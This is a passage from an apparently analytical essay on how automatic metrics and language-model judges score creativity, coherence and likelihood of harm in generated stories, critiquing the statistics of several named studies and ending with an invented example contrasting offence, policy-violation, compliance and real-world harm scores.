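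Length may explain some of the odder correlations. Among the human stories, the compression ratio had its strongest positive correlations with elaboration and creativity, and EAD had its strongest negative ones with the same two qualities. Readers are unlikely to prefer repetitive grammar and a small vocabulary, but a longer story has more room for the details they reward. Longer texts also compress better and repeat more common words. EAD is supposed to correct for length, but for a 300-word story and a vocabulary of 50,000, the expected number of different words is 299.1. The correction therefore changes the score by only 0.3%, and both statistics may have been measuring length.

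About 91% of the readers were native speakers of Italian, and every story was available in both Italian and English. Each model translated its own stories, but Gemini 3 Pro translated the human ones, so anyone who read a human story in Italian was reading Gemini's sentences. This could have made the human and model stories seem more alike. It also weakens the link between readers' scores and statistics that depend on the exact English wording.

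### One judge with very high marks

The same study found that its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, also matched readers' opinions poorly. The judge gave all the machine stories a 5 for creativity, which left them unranked, so Tutone and colleagues could compare its ranking with the readers' only on the human stories. For those stories, Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

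Seven of the eleven correlations were statistically significant, so the paper overstates its case in concluding that the judge's scores "completely failed to correlate" with human ones. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity. That is about ten points lost across 100 stories, so at most ten stories can have lost a whole point. The correlation of 0.23 depends on how readers rated that small group, and a judge that used more of the scale could do better or worse.

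The result for surprise is harder to excuse, because the judge's scores were lower there, averaging 4.77, and still showed no sign of agreeing with readers' scores. The judge's creativity scores may also reflect a different definition of creativity. Readers' creativity scores correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most closely with elaboration and not with surprise.

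The study tested only one judge, a 2024 model chosen partly because anyone can download it and repeat the work. The model's scores did not spread across the scale, which is a good reason to check any judge's spread of scores before using it, but other models may behave differently.

### Experts who agreed with the statistics

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, found a much closer match between statistical metrics and human judgements. They asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and had 431 stories after discarding unusable responses. Two psychology graduate students with creative writing experience served as the experts and rated every story. Another 96 people rated 273 of the stories, with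 five ratings each. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all 431.

The researchers' main statistic, which they call semantic diversity, is a story's average embedding distance from every other story written from the same three words. They measured surprise from changes between consecutive sentences. Their novelty score compares how far apart in meaning the words of a story are with the figure for the whole collection:

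novelty = 2 × |D(story) − D(all stories)|

The vertical bars remove the sign of the difference, so a story whose words are unusually *similar* in meaning also counts as novel.

Human stories scored higher than machine stories on diversity, novelty and surprise, and experts also rated them 1.25 points higher for creativity on a five-point scale. Non-experts preferred the machine stories by 1.19 points, and the three model judges preferred them by 1.85. In a regression that held the other statistics constant, semantic diversity had by far the largest coefficient for experts, 0.56, but its coefficient was −0.32 for non-experts and −0.58 for the model judges. Non-experts and model judges instead gave higher scores to stories with a larger number of different words, and the machine stories were longer.

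The regression is weak evidence that the experts recognised creativity or that the statistics measured it, because it had no term for whether a person or a machine had written the story. The published averages and standard deviations imply that this difference accounts for roughly 46% of the variance in the experts' ratings and 66% in the judges'. Any statistic that differs between human and machine stories would therefore appear to predict the ratings, even if it could not distinguish a good human story from a bad one.

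The experts also guessed who had written each story and were right 94% of the time, so they may have marked stories down for sounding like a machine. But the non-experts guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the machine's work, so recognizing machine writing does not always lead readers to mark it down.

The experts also read more stories, all 431, while the non-experts read about 14 each. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the machine stories, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. A story set in the heart of a bustling city may seem stale to someone who has read 200 others but not to someone who has read three. Semantic diversity makes the same kind of comparison, since it scores each story against the others. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, readers saw only a few stories each, all from different premises, so they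 had little chance to notice such repetition.

### Detecting creativity or detecting machines

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested several of the same metrics on film plots, labelling 150 human plots "creative" and 150 machine plots "uncreative". As a check, annotators picked the more creative plot or idea from 30 random pairs in each of the study's datasets, and their choices matched the labels 73% of the time. The labels are therefore a rough guide to creativity, but a metric could get a perfect score just by recognising machine prose.

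The Creativity Index distinguished human plots from machine plots very well. This version averages over phrase lengths instead of summing, so it runs from 0 to 1. Human plots averaged 0.72 and machine plots 0.53, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in each group. Perplexity hardly differed between the groups. Machine plots also had more repetitive grammar, with many variations on "her life takes a turn when she meets".

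The index did not separate creative from uncreative ideas in two other tests. Unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems received almost the same scores (0.76 and 0.75). Accepted and rejected research papers had the same average score (0.71). Lu and colleagues conclude that the index measures variety of wording more than originality of ideas.

The size of the gap also depends on the length of the phrases counted. Human plots scored 0.48 and machine plots 0.26 against one reference collection when only five-word phrases were counted. With phrases of 5 to 11 words, they scored 0.87 and 0.78. Few long phrases match anything, so including them adds numbers close to 1 to both averages and shrinks the difference. Lu and colleagues probably also raised the human scores by leaving out well-known films, whose plots the web collection would be more likely to contain.

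A rough calculation shows how one statistic could produce the very different results in these studies. If human stories are coded 1 and machine stories 0, this authorship code correlates at about 0.85 with the Creativity Index in Lu and colleagues' data, and at about 0.68 with the experts' ratings in Ismayilzada and colleagues' data. If a set of stories had both properties, and the index had no relation to the ratings within either the human or the machine stories, the overall correlation would still be 0.85 × 0.68, or about 0.58. The readers in the study by Tutone and colleagues liked the machine stories very slightly more, so the authorship code correlates at about −0.06 with their ratings. With these readers in place of the experts, the overall correlation would be about −0.05.

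The same useless metric would look good in one study and worthless in the other. The real statistics may not be useless, but to find out, researchers should report correlations separately for human and machine stories, as Tutone and colleagues did in an appendix. Among their machine stories, only embedding diversity had correlations with readers' ratings above 0.2 in absolute value. Those correlations were negative and were with authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency, not creativity.

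### A judge that agreed with its annotators

Habibzadeh, Khoshtab and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation*, are much more positive about model judges. They studied children's stories that illustrate Persian proverbs. To choose a reliable judge, they had three graduate students and eight language models rate the same 80 stories, 40 written by humans and 40 by GPT-4.1. The students' combined creativity ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.83. The researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Pro and report 0.79 for it, which looks nearly as good.

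The 0.79, however, describes a panel of four: the three students and Gemini. The students agreed with each other, so the panel would look fairly consistent whoever joined it. An intraclass correlation of 0.83 for three raters implies a correlation of about 0.62 between any two of them. Suppose the fourth member produced random numbers. Of the six possible pairs of raters, three would still have a correlation of 0.62 and three would have 0, for an average of 0.31. The formula for the reliability of several raters then gives

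4 × 0.31 / (1 + 3 × 0.31) = 0.64

Random scores would therefore get about 0.64, and 0.79 should be read against that figure, not against zero.

Habibzadeh and colleagues also compared Gemini directly with the students' average, and the intraclass correlation for creativity was 0.55. This is again a figure for combined ratings, and it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.38. Tutone and colleagues' tau of 0.23 for their judge corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.35 if the scores follow a bell curve. Theirs did not, so the conversion is crude. Still, the underlying agreement on creativity may have been much the same in both studies, even though one group describes its judge as a reliable proxy for people and the other considers its judge fundamentally unreliable.

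Gemini also used the scale differently from the students. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises differences in level as well as in order, was only 0.09 between Gemini and the students' average. For creativity alone, GPT-4o would have been a better choice, since it scored 0.69 against the students' average and Gemini scored 0.55. The researchers preferred Gemini because it did best on three of the five criteria when they pooled its ratings with the students'. They chose it using the same 80 stories on which they report its agreement, which tends to overstate the chosen model's agreement.

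In a small independent check from a later experiment, annotators compared 40 first drafts by another model with revised versions and preferred the revision in 65% of pairs. Their preferences correlated at 0.24 with the change in Gemini's creativity score, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 40 pairs. The study's embedding-based statistics had the same weakness that the scrambled passage showed. Stories by Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest novelty scores of any model but got low ratings from Gemini, and the researchers attribute the novelty to unstable meaning.

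### Do judges prefer machine-written stories?

Researchers often say that model judges are biased towards machine-written text. The average creativity scores in these studies are less uniform than that suggests.

| Study | Rater | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues | Readers | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
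| | Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| | Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | 2.41 | 4.26 |
| Lu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.69 | 2.02 |

Llama scored machine stories 0.10 points higher than human ones for creativity, about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11. The readers' gap could easily be chance, while Llama's is statistically significant because its scores varied so little. The evidence of bias is stronger for novelty, where Llama's gap was 0.70 points and the readers' was 0.15, and for fluency, where the gaps were 0.57 and 0.19. Llama had not written any of the stories, so its scores favoured machine writing in general rather than its own.

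In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the judges' preference was much stronger than the experts' and somewhat stronger than the non-experts'. Whether this is a bias depends on whose taste the metric is meant to represent.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, gave human film plots higher average scores than machine plots. Lu and colleagues tried several models and prompts and reported the configuration that best separated the two groups, so this is a best case rather than a typical result. They also report that, despite the difference in averages, the same judge was right only 51% of the time in a test that counted a plot as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. That cutoff was far too strict for this judge, since only three of the 300 plots passed, all of them human. If its scores were roughly bell-shaped, it would rate a random human plot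 above a random machine plot about three times in four.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did well in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), where its ratings of both human and machine texts were close to those of human annotators. GPT-4o rated the same texts and gave the machine ones higher scores. Knowing that a judge is a language model is therefore not enough to predict which texts it will prefer.

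Where the preference exists, length and familiarity are the most likely causes. The judges in the study of five-sentence stories gave higher scores to longer ones. Llama gave lower originality and novelty scores to stories with higher perplexity, meaning those whose text was harder for it to predict. Part of this pattern could reflect the difference between human and machine prose, but Tutone and colleagues found a similar pattern among the human stories alone.

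Asking a judge to reason before scoring does not reliably weaken the correlation between a response's length and its score. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026), which scored multi-step creativity exercises rather than fiction, separated analysing a response from scoring it. This lowered the correlation by about 6% compared with direct scoring, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it.

Language-model judges may also be better at finding good phrases than bad ones. When Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick out the phrases that writers had found novel, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 41 out of 100, compared with about 10 for random selection. For phrases that did not fit their context, GPT-5 scored under 14 and random selection about 2. GPT-5's count of novel phrases helped to predict which passage expert writers preferred when one was written by a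 human and the other by a model, and it did so slightly better than the Creativity Index. The count was a weaker predictor when both passages came from models and the readers were members of the public (odds ratio 1.24, against 1.88 for the experts).

### Scorers trained on readers' preferences

The best of the scorers that Fein and colleagues trained on Reddit readers' choices gives each story a number r, and treats the probability that readers prefer story A to story B as

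P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a reader chooses A is 73%. Training adjusts the model to make the readers' actual choices as probable as possible.

This scorer reached 78% on the test pairs, compared with 73% for the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 58% to 60% for small open models. Careful selection of training pairs mattered more than their number. A small scorer reached only about 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs matched without regard to publication date. With over a million pairs that controlled for date but not for length, accuracy stopped at about 70%, and the scorer learned to pick the longer story.

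Both stories in each of those pairs came from people, so the scorer could not succeed by recognising machine prose. To test it on machine stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They then showed the highest- and lowest-scoring story from each 64 to between 10 and 13 people. The readers chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the other 41% of the time. The scorer did better than Claude, which did no better than chance, but 57% to 41% is a small margin for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

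The fall from 78% to 57% probably exaggerates how much the scorer got worse. The Reddit labels combine many readers' votes, while the 57% measures agreement with individual choices. Individual readers often disagree about stories by similar models, so even a perfect scorer would have fallen well short of 100%. The models' stories may also have differed less in quality than those on Reddit.

*Beyond Correctness* reports weaker agreement with human judgement. Its researchers built 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, from fiction and poetry to advertising copy. They removed texts with grammatical or factual errors and tried to match the lengths, so that the texts in each pair should differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, and a pair entered the dataset only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the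 better text and the scores differed by at least a point. In picking the better text, four conventional trained scorers averaged 52.7% accuracy and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%, when guessing would give 50%.

These averages combine very different results. On the English pairs, the prompted judges ranged from 46.4% for Qwen 3 to 68.7% for Doubao 1.5 Pro, and one of the trained scorers reached 62.6%. With 1,200 pairs, luck is not a plausible explanation for either the 68.7% or the 62.6%, although the paper describes both groups as no better than chance. The average for the trained scorers may also be wrong, because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

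The paper's headline figure of 81.8%, for scorers that write out their reasoning before deciding, comes from one model in one language. The three models of this type averaged about 65% across both languages. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, found that training their scorers to explain themselves first lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. There is no good evidence yet that written reasoning in itself improves judgements of fiction.

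*Beyond Correctness* also warns that accuracy varies widely between genres. On Chinese poetry, it ranges from 18.2% to 81.8% depending on the scorer. These figures match 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and most of the other Chinese poetry results are also multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that very few pairs were tested. With so few pairs, differences this large would occur by chance. The fiction results are steadier, and some are encouraging. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the annotators' favourite in 65.7% of English fiction pairs and 80.2% of Chinese ones.

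The two benchmarks therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The conventional scorers in *Beyond Correctness* were general-purpose models, apart from one designed for mathematics, and none had trained on Fein and colleagues' story preferences. These scorers' poor results show that a model built to identify helpful or correct answers doesn't necessarily identify good fiction, but not how well a scorer trained on stories would do on the same pairs.

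## Do automatic metrics track human judgements of coherence?

Automatic coherence scores agree only weakly with readers about single stories, but they are much better at ranking language models by the average coherence of their stories. Coherence looks easier to measure than creativity because some failures are matters of fact, such as a character who dies in one chapter and is alive in a later one. Researchers have recently tried to find specific contradictions like this instead of rating a whole story, which avoids some of the problems with ratings but covers only part of what readers mean by coherence.

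### Cohesion, local coherence and global coherence

Cohesion consists of the visible links in a text: connectives such as "because" and "however", repeated words, and pronouns that refer back to something. A text has local coherence if each sentence follows sensibly from the one before, and global coherence if the plot as a whole makes sense and doesn't contradict itself. A text can have plenty of cohesion and make no sense:

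> The river froze because the clock was hungry. The clock therefore sold the river. However, the river had already eaten.

The clockmaker story has fewer connectives, but its sentences follow well from one another. Its global coherence depends on whether the reader accepts the stopped clocks as magic.

Cohesion indices measure the visible links in a text. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (Maisto, 2026) counts several types of connective and measures how often neighbouring sentences repeat content words. Another index measures how consistently the main verbs stay in one tense. Marco and colleagues calculated, among other statistics, an entity grid, which tracks characters and objects. The grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each character or object, and the score depends on how mentions continue from row to row. In the clockmaker story, the daughter appears in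 all four sentences and the clocks in the last three.

The simplest statistic for local coherence is the average embedding similarity between neighbouring sentences. A story that only repeats one sentence gets the highest possible score. This similarity measure is nearly the reverse of the diversity statistic from the creativity studies, so an abrupt change of subject can raise a story's creativity score and lower its coherence score.

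Next-sentence prediction uses BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT was trained on pairs of sentences to predict whether the second followed the first in the original text. In half the pairs, the second sentence was random. Random sentences are usually about something else, so a model can do well at this task by detecting changes of topic. It might therefore accept a contradiction that stays on topic, such as "The river froze. The river had never frozen."

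In *How interesting and coherent are the stories generated by a large-scale neural language model?*, Callan and Foster (2023) tried both approaches on 100 very short stories by GPT-Neo, an early open model. At least six people rated how much sense each story made, and the average was 3.42 out of 7. Yet next-sentence prediction accepted 497 of the 531 pairs of neighbouring sentences. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero with 100 stories. BERTScore, which compares embeddings word by word, had a correlation of 0.21 when applied to neighbouring sentences and 0.25 when it compared each sentence with the premise. The story that scored highest on the second version repeated the phrase "years later" as one alien fleet after another arrived.

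### Ranking systems and ranking stories

HANNA, the dataset of rated stories mentioned earlier, allowed a much larger comparison. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) took 96 premises from Reddit and collected a human story and one from each of ten automatic systems for every premise, 1,056 stories in all. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to the premise, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The researchers then compared these ratings with 72 automatic metrics. The best of the ten systems was GPT-2, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that the same metric can match human ratings poorly when comparing individual stories and well when comparing systems.

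The workers often disagreed. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, and was 0.29 for coherence (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.48). By Spearman's formula, even a perfect metric could then correlate with the coherence ratings at only about 0.54, or between 0.32 and 0.69 given the confidence interval.

The best metric for the coherence of single stories was a count of repeated three-word phrases. Its correlation with human judgements was 0.38, which is respectable given that ceiling. Systems of that period often got stuck in loops, so repetition was a good sign that a story had broken down. The count would probably be less useful for current models, which seldom do this.

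At the level of systems, the best correlation for coherence was 0.88. An invented example shows how the two figures can differ so much. Three systems have each written four stories, and the scores appear in the same order for readers and metric:

| System | Readers' scores | Metric's scores | Readers' average | Metric's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 40, 10, 30 | 2.5 | 25 |
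| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 30, 50, 20, 40 | 3.5 | 35 |
| C | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40, 60, 30, 50 | 4.5 | 45 |

The system-level correlation, calculated from the averages, is 1. Within each system, the correlation is exactly 0, and the metric doesn't help choose that system's best story. Across all 12 stories, the correlation is 0.35, which comes entirely from differences between systems.

Averaging over n stories also shrinks the random error in both sets of scores by a factor of √n. HANNA has 96 stories per system, so the error shrinks almost tenfold, and the averages can reveal differences between systems that are too small to detect from a pair of stories.

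Something like the invented example may have happened in HANNA. The published averages and confidence intervals imply that a metric that ignored the text and gave every story its system's average coherence rating would have a correlation of roughly 0.3 with the ratings of single stories. The best real metric reached 0.38, so much of its success could have come from distinguishing the typical output of good systems from that of bad ones.

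The correlation of 0.88 is also less impressive than it looks, because one system, HINT, had an average coherence rating of 2.38, while the other nine were between 2.86 and 3.31. A metric that gave HINT a low score and all the others the same higher score would have a correlation of 0.80. Kendall's tau is less sensitive to a single outlier, because it depends only on how many pairs are in the right order. Among the metrics that the paper compares in its main text, the highest tau for coherence was 0.56, so the metric ordered about 35 of the 45 pairs of systems as readers did. Chhun and colleagues also found that, for coherence and most other criteria, removing a few of the weakest systems made the correlations much worse.

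Even a perfect ranking of these systems would not have shown that a metric measures coherence in particular, because a metric of engagement would have done equally well. Readers' average ratings put the ten systems in the same order on both criteria, apart from a tie between two systems on coherence. On single stories, the ratings for coherence and engagement were correlated (tau = 0.62). Metrics that did well on one criterion also tended to do well on the others, so they may have been measuring general quality.

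### Model judges on the same stories

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, had four language models rate the HANNA stories. Three were open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and the fourth was GPT-3.5. The best, a version of Llama 2 called Beluga-13B, had a tau of 0.25 for single stories, averaged over the six criteria. None of the older metrics in the comparison exceeded 0.18. A tau of 0.25 means that, leaving ties aside, the model's ratings and the readers' ratings put 62.5% of story pairs in the same order.

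For ranking systems, Beluga's average tau was 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the best older metric and 0.73 for a single human rater. The human figure is slightly inflated because each rater's scores also counted towards the average they were compared with. On coherence alone, Beluga's tau was 0.78 and Llama-13B's was 0.87, which means Llama-13B put 42 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings.

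More detailed instructions did not help. When the prompt included the guidelines the human raters had used, Llama-13B's tau for coherence fell from 0.87 to 0.56, or from 42 correctly ordered pairs of systems to 35, and Beluga's fell from 0.78 to 0.69. With only ten systems, a few close pairs can change tau considerably, but the guidelines also lowered the correlations on single stories for all four judges.

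Beluga was far more consistent than the human raters. Three runs of the same prompt gave coherence scores with a reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.29 for three people. This comparison favours Beluga, since repeated runs of one model share the same biases while three people have different ones. Human annotators separately checked 100 of Beluga's explanations, covering all six criteria, and found unsupported claims about the story in 31%.

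The researchers then used the judges to rate stories by five newer models. Beluga gave these models average coherence scores between 4.10 and 4.38, and gave the human stories 3.55. The researchers concluded that language models write short stories at least as well as people do. No human readers rated the new stories, so this conclusion depends on the assumption that a judge that could rank ten weak systems can also compare good machine stories with human ones. This is a case of distribution shift, where researchers validate a metric on one kind of text and use it on another.

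Maisto scored HANNA stories without a model judge. His score combines 29 linguistic features, including cohesion indices, and measures whether a story is closer on these features to award-winning novels or to self-published and critically dismissed ones. Its tau with readers' ratings was 0.345, which the paper compares with Beluga's 0.25. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Beluga's is the average of six correlations, each with a single criterion, while Maisto compared his score with an average of all six ratings, which is less noisy and so easier to match.

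Maisto also tuned the feature weights by trial and error on HANNA itself, then tried eight formulas for the final score, with tau ranging from 0.08 to 0.345. The best tau overstates how well that formula would do on new stories. The tuning sharply reduced the weight of six kinds of connective because many short stories contain none of them, so the result is better evidence for measuring style in general than for measuring coherence by counting connectives.

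The 2024 judge models were small by current standards. Newer ones can process far longer texts and quote the passages that support their verdicts. Researchers now ask them to list the contradictions in a story, which a person can check one by one, instead of giving the whole story a mark out of five.

### Coherence in detective stories

*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* instead defines coherence by what a reader can work out. It uses detective stories because their clues should support a hidden fact, the identity of the culprit. Twenty people read mysteries one paragraph at a time and guessed the culprit from four suspects after each paragraph. The coherence score is the share of paragraphs after which the guess is right. A reader who is right after 15 of 25 paragraphs gives the story a score of 0.6.

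Surprise is the share of wrong guesses, here 0.4. For any one reader, the two scores must add up to 1, so a story cannot score high on both. A good mystery seems to do so because readers see the clues differently once they know the answer. The study represents this with two readers, one careful and one gullible. The researchers created the gullible reader by prompting OpenAI's o3-mini to take every event at face value. If the careful reader guesses correctly after 15 of the paragraphs and the gullible one after 5, the fair-play score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

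The automatic version of the coherence score replaces human guesses with guesses drawn from the model that wrote the story. At several points in the story, the model generates between 5 and 20 possible continuations, and the most common culprit in them counts as the guess.

The participants also rated the coherence of 54 generated stories and 11 by Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie. These ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the score based on human guesses and 0.11 with the automatic score. Both correlations are statistically significant, but all the ratings came from the same 20 people, so the significance may be overstated if the analysis treated every rating as independent.

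The relation is weak partly because the coherence score measures how early a reader can identify the culprit. A story that names the murderer in its first paragraph can get a perfect score, whatever happens afterwards. The Sherlock Holmes stories scored higher on coherence (0.75) than the Hercule Poirot stories (0.66), probably because Conan Doyle often does less to hide the culprit. The Poirot stories scored higher on fair play (0.33, against 0.07 for Holmes), which fits Christie's reputation for misdirection, although the comparison covers only five Poirot and six Holmes stories.

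A correlation of 0.16 can be real and still be of little use for judging a single story. Its square is 0.026, so the score accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in readers' ratings. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that the metric picks the more coherent of two random stories is

1/2 + arcsin(0.16) / π = 0.55

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the metric makes about five more correct choices per hundred than chance. The automatic score, which has a correlation of 0.11, makes between three and four more.

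The same metric could be useful for comparing systems if there are enough stories. If readers' ratings of two systems differ by half a standard deviation, the metric's averages should differ by about 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 standard deviations. With one story from each system, the better system would score higher about 52% of the time. This rises to 71% with 100 stories each and 96% with 1,000 each. The calculation assumes that no other difference between the systems affects their scores. If longer stories also score higher, and the worse system writes longer ones, its average could be higher, and adding more stories would then make the wrong ranking more likely.

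### Planting a contradiction

Researchers can insert an error into a story themselves instead of relying on ratings. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) define a continuity error as a statement whose opposite follows from the rest of the story and what readers know about the world. They built a test from short fairy tales, myths and historical fiction.

Suppose the first act of a longer clockmaker story establishes that the father is blind. A language model rewrites the whole story so that he can see, changing other details as needed. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In the combined story, the father is blind in the first act but reads a letter in the third.

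The researchers changed only facts of middling importance, since changing a trivial fact may affect nothing and changing a central one can ruin the story. They discarded stories with more than five changes. They kept a story only if GPT-4o, shown the changed lines, identified a contradiction in at least four of five attempts. At least three people then checked each remaining error, and a majority accepted 207 of about 300. Adding an equal number of unaltered stories brought the test to 414 items, which average 731 words.

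A detector must classify each story as containing an error or not. For the stricter score, it must also identify a sentence that contains the error and a sentence that the error contradicts. Always answering "no error" gets 50% on both scores, because half the stories are unaltered.

A simple detector might check every pair of sentences with a model trained to recognise contradictions. Ahuja and colleagues included one as a baseline. Such a detector can mistake a change in the story for a contradiction. In the clockmaker story, the clocks are out of step in one sentence and right in another, and a pairwise check cannot take account of what happened in between. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the length of the story. A story of 50 sentences has 2,450 ordered pairs, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 25 false alarms.

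Language models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, did poorly on the test, and giving them more time to reason did not reliably help. On another 200 stories, averaging 2,703 words, almost all the models were close to chance at telling flawed stories from unaltered ones. Those models are now old, but the test remains useful. The researchers know where each error is, so they can calculate how many a detector misses and how often it raises a false alarm, which they couldn't do from ratings. They can also vary the length of the story, and noisy ratings do not limit the result as they did in HANNA.

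However, the answers are known only for the errors the researchers planted, which all contradict a fact from the first act. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this type of error is quite general, since someone who acts out of character also contradicts something the story has established. But an abandoned subplot or a series of unrelated events contradicts nothing, so a detector could score perfectly on this test and still miss both.

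Some contradictions also don't damage the story. The literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan distinguishes plot holes that damage the plot from those that serve a symbolic purpose, but the test counts both as errors. Its definition could count the stopped clocks that show the right time as an error, even if a reader thinks they make the story good.

The unaltered stories count as free of errors, so a detector that finds a real plot hole in an old fairy tale is marked wrong. The altered stories also contain a few lines by a modern language model among older human prose, and a detector could use the change of style as a clue. The limit of five changes makes that clue harder to use, but a stronger safeguard would be to use stories rewritten consistently throughout as the error-free examples.

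The researchers also ran their best detector on machine-written summaries and modern retellings of classic stories. It flagged plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the originals, and over 100% more often in the retellings. Some of these may be false alarms, because a summary can leave out the explanation for an event without contradicting anything. The planted errors do not test how the detector handles such gaps.

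### Contradictions that nobody planted

Errors that arise naturally are more varied, but nobody has a complete list of them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, asked a range of models to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words from 2,000 prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for 19 types of error, from mismatched names to forgotten abilities. For every contradiction, it had to quote the passages involved and explain why they conflict.

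Longer stories have more room for errors, so the study reports errors per 10,000 words:

error density = number of errors / (number of words / 10,000)

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 reported errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. Per 10,000 words, GPT-5 had 0.113 reported errors and GPT-4o had 0.711. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and LongAlign-13B had the highest rate, at 3.664.

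GPT-5's figure is about one reported error in 88,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. Either GPT-5 was remarkably consistent or the judge missed many of its errors. A person can use the quotations to check the errors the judge reported, but not to find the ones it missed. Planting known contradictions in the same stories would help show which explanation is right.

Some of the reported errors are doubtful as well. In one of the paper's examples, John went to the cinema yesterday and this morning told his colleagues about last night's film, which is consistent. In another, a shy student suddenly boasts in front of the class, and her classmates are surprised. Her boast could be a lapse in characterisation or the start of the plot.

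Dividing by length does not remove every effect of length. A very short story has few earlier facts to contradict, and *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same judge, warns that a model can look more consistent than it is by writing less than the prompt requested. Li, Guo and colleagues also rank models by a second score, the number of words divided by one plus the number of errors, which favours long stories instead. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500 and beats an error-free story of 4,000 words.

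Very long stories can also look more coherent than they are because a judge may miss a larger share of their contradictions. According to *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), when a judge reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the text. Suppose the judge finds all 5 errors in a 10,000-word story but only 10 of the 50 in a 100,000-word story. The longer story would appear to have a fifth as many errors per word, even though the true rates are equal.

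To compare stories of different lengths, the paper places a marker near the end of each story so that a section of fixed size follows it. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. Every story then has the same amount of text in which errors can count. The judge must still find the earlier passage in the preceding text, which is harder in a longer story, so the scores could still favour longer stories. Planting the earlier passage at different distances before the marker would show how large this effect is.

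## What does a score for likelihood of harm measure?

A careful reader can find a contradiction in a story without looking beyond the text. Whether the story will harm anyone depends on who reads it and what they do afterwards, so harm metrics usually measure something easier. At least four different quantities go by names such as "harm score" or "likelihood of harm":

- offence, the chance that a reader would find the text offensive
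- policy violation, the chance that the text breaks a written rule
- compliance, how fully a model did what a harmful request asked
- real-world harm, the chance that someone is hurt because the text exists

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a crime story that explains how to poison a person without getting caught, and the reply includes this passage:

> "You're a stupid old crook, Marlow," said the inspector. Marlow only smiled and poured the tea. His first wife had taken it sweet as well, and nobody had ever thought to test the sugar.

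In a second version, the inspector is polite, but Marlow recalls which poison he used, how much of it, and where he bought it. Invented scores for the two versions might look like this:

| Quantity | Original passage | Polite version with details |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readers who find it offensive | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability that it breaks a rule against instructions for violence | 0.05 | 0.90 |
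| Compliance with the request | 0 | 0.88 |
| Chance that someone is poisoned because of it | Unknown | Unknown, but higher |

The second version is more dangerous than the original but less offensive, so a filter for offensive language would remove the wrong one. The policy score also depends on what the policy forbids. Under the rules of a children's website that forbids any mention of murder, both versions should score close to 1.

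The last row is hard to fill in because it depends on facts outside the text. If each reader had a one in 10 million chance of using the second version to poison someone, the chance of at least one poisoning would be about 0.01% with 1,000 readers and 63% with 10 million. The other three scores would be the same in both cases. The last row should also leave out poisonings by people who would have found the same information elsewhere.

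### Offence and the share of readers who object

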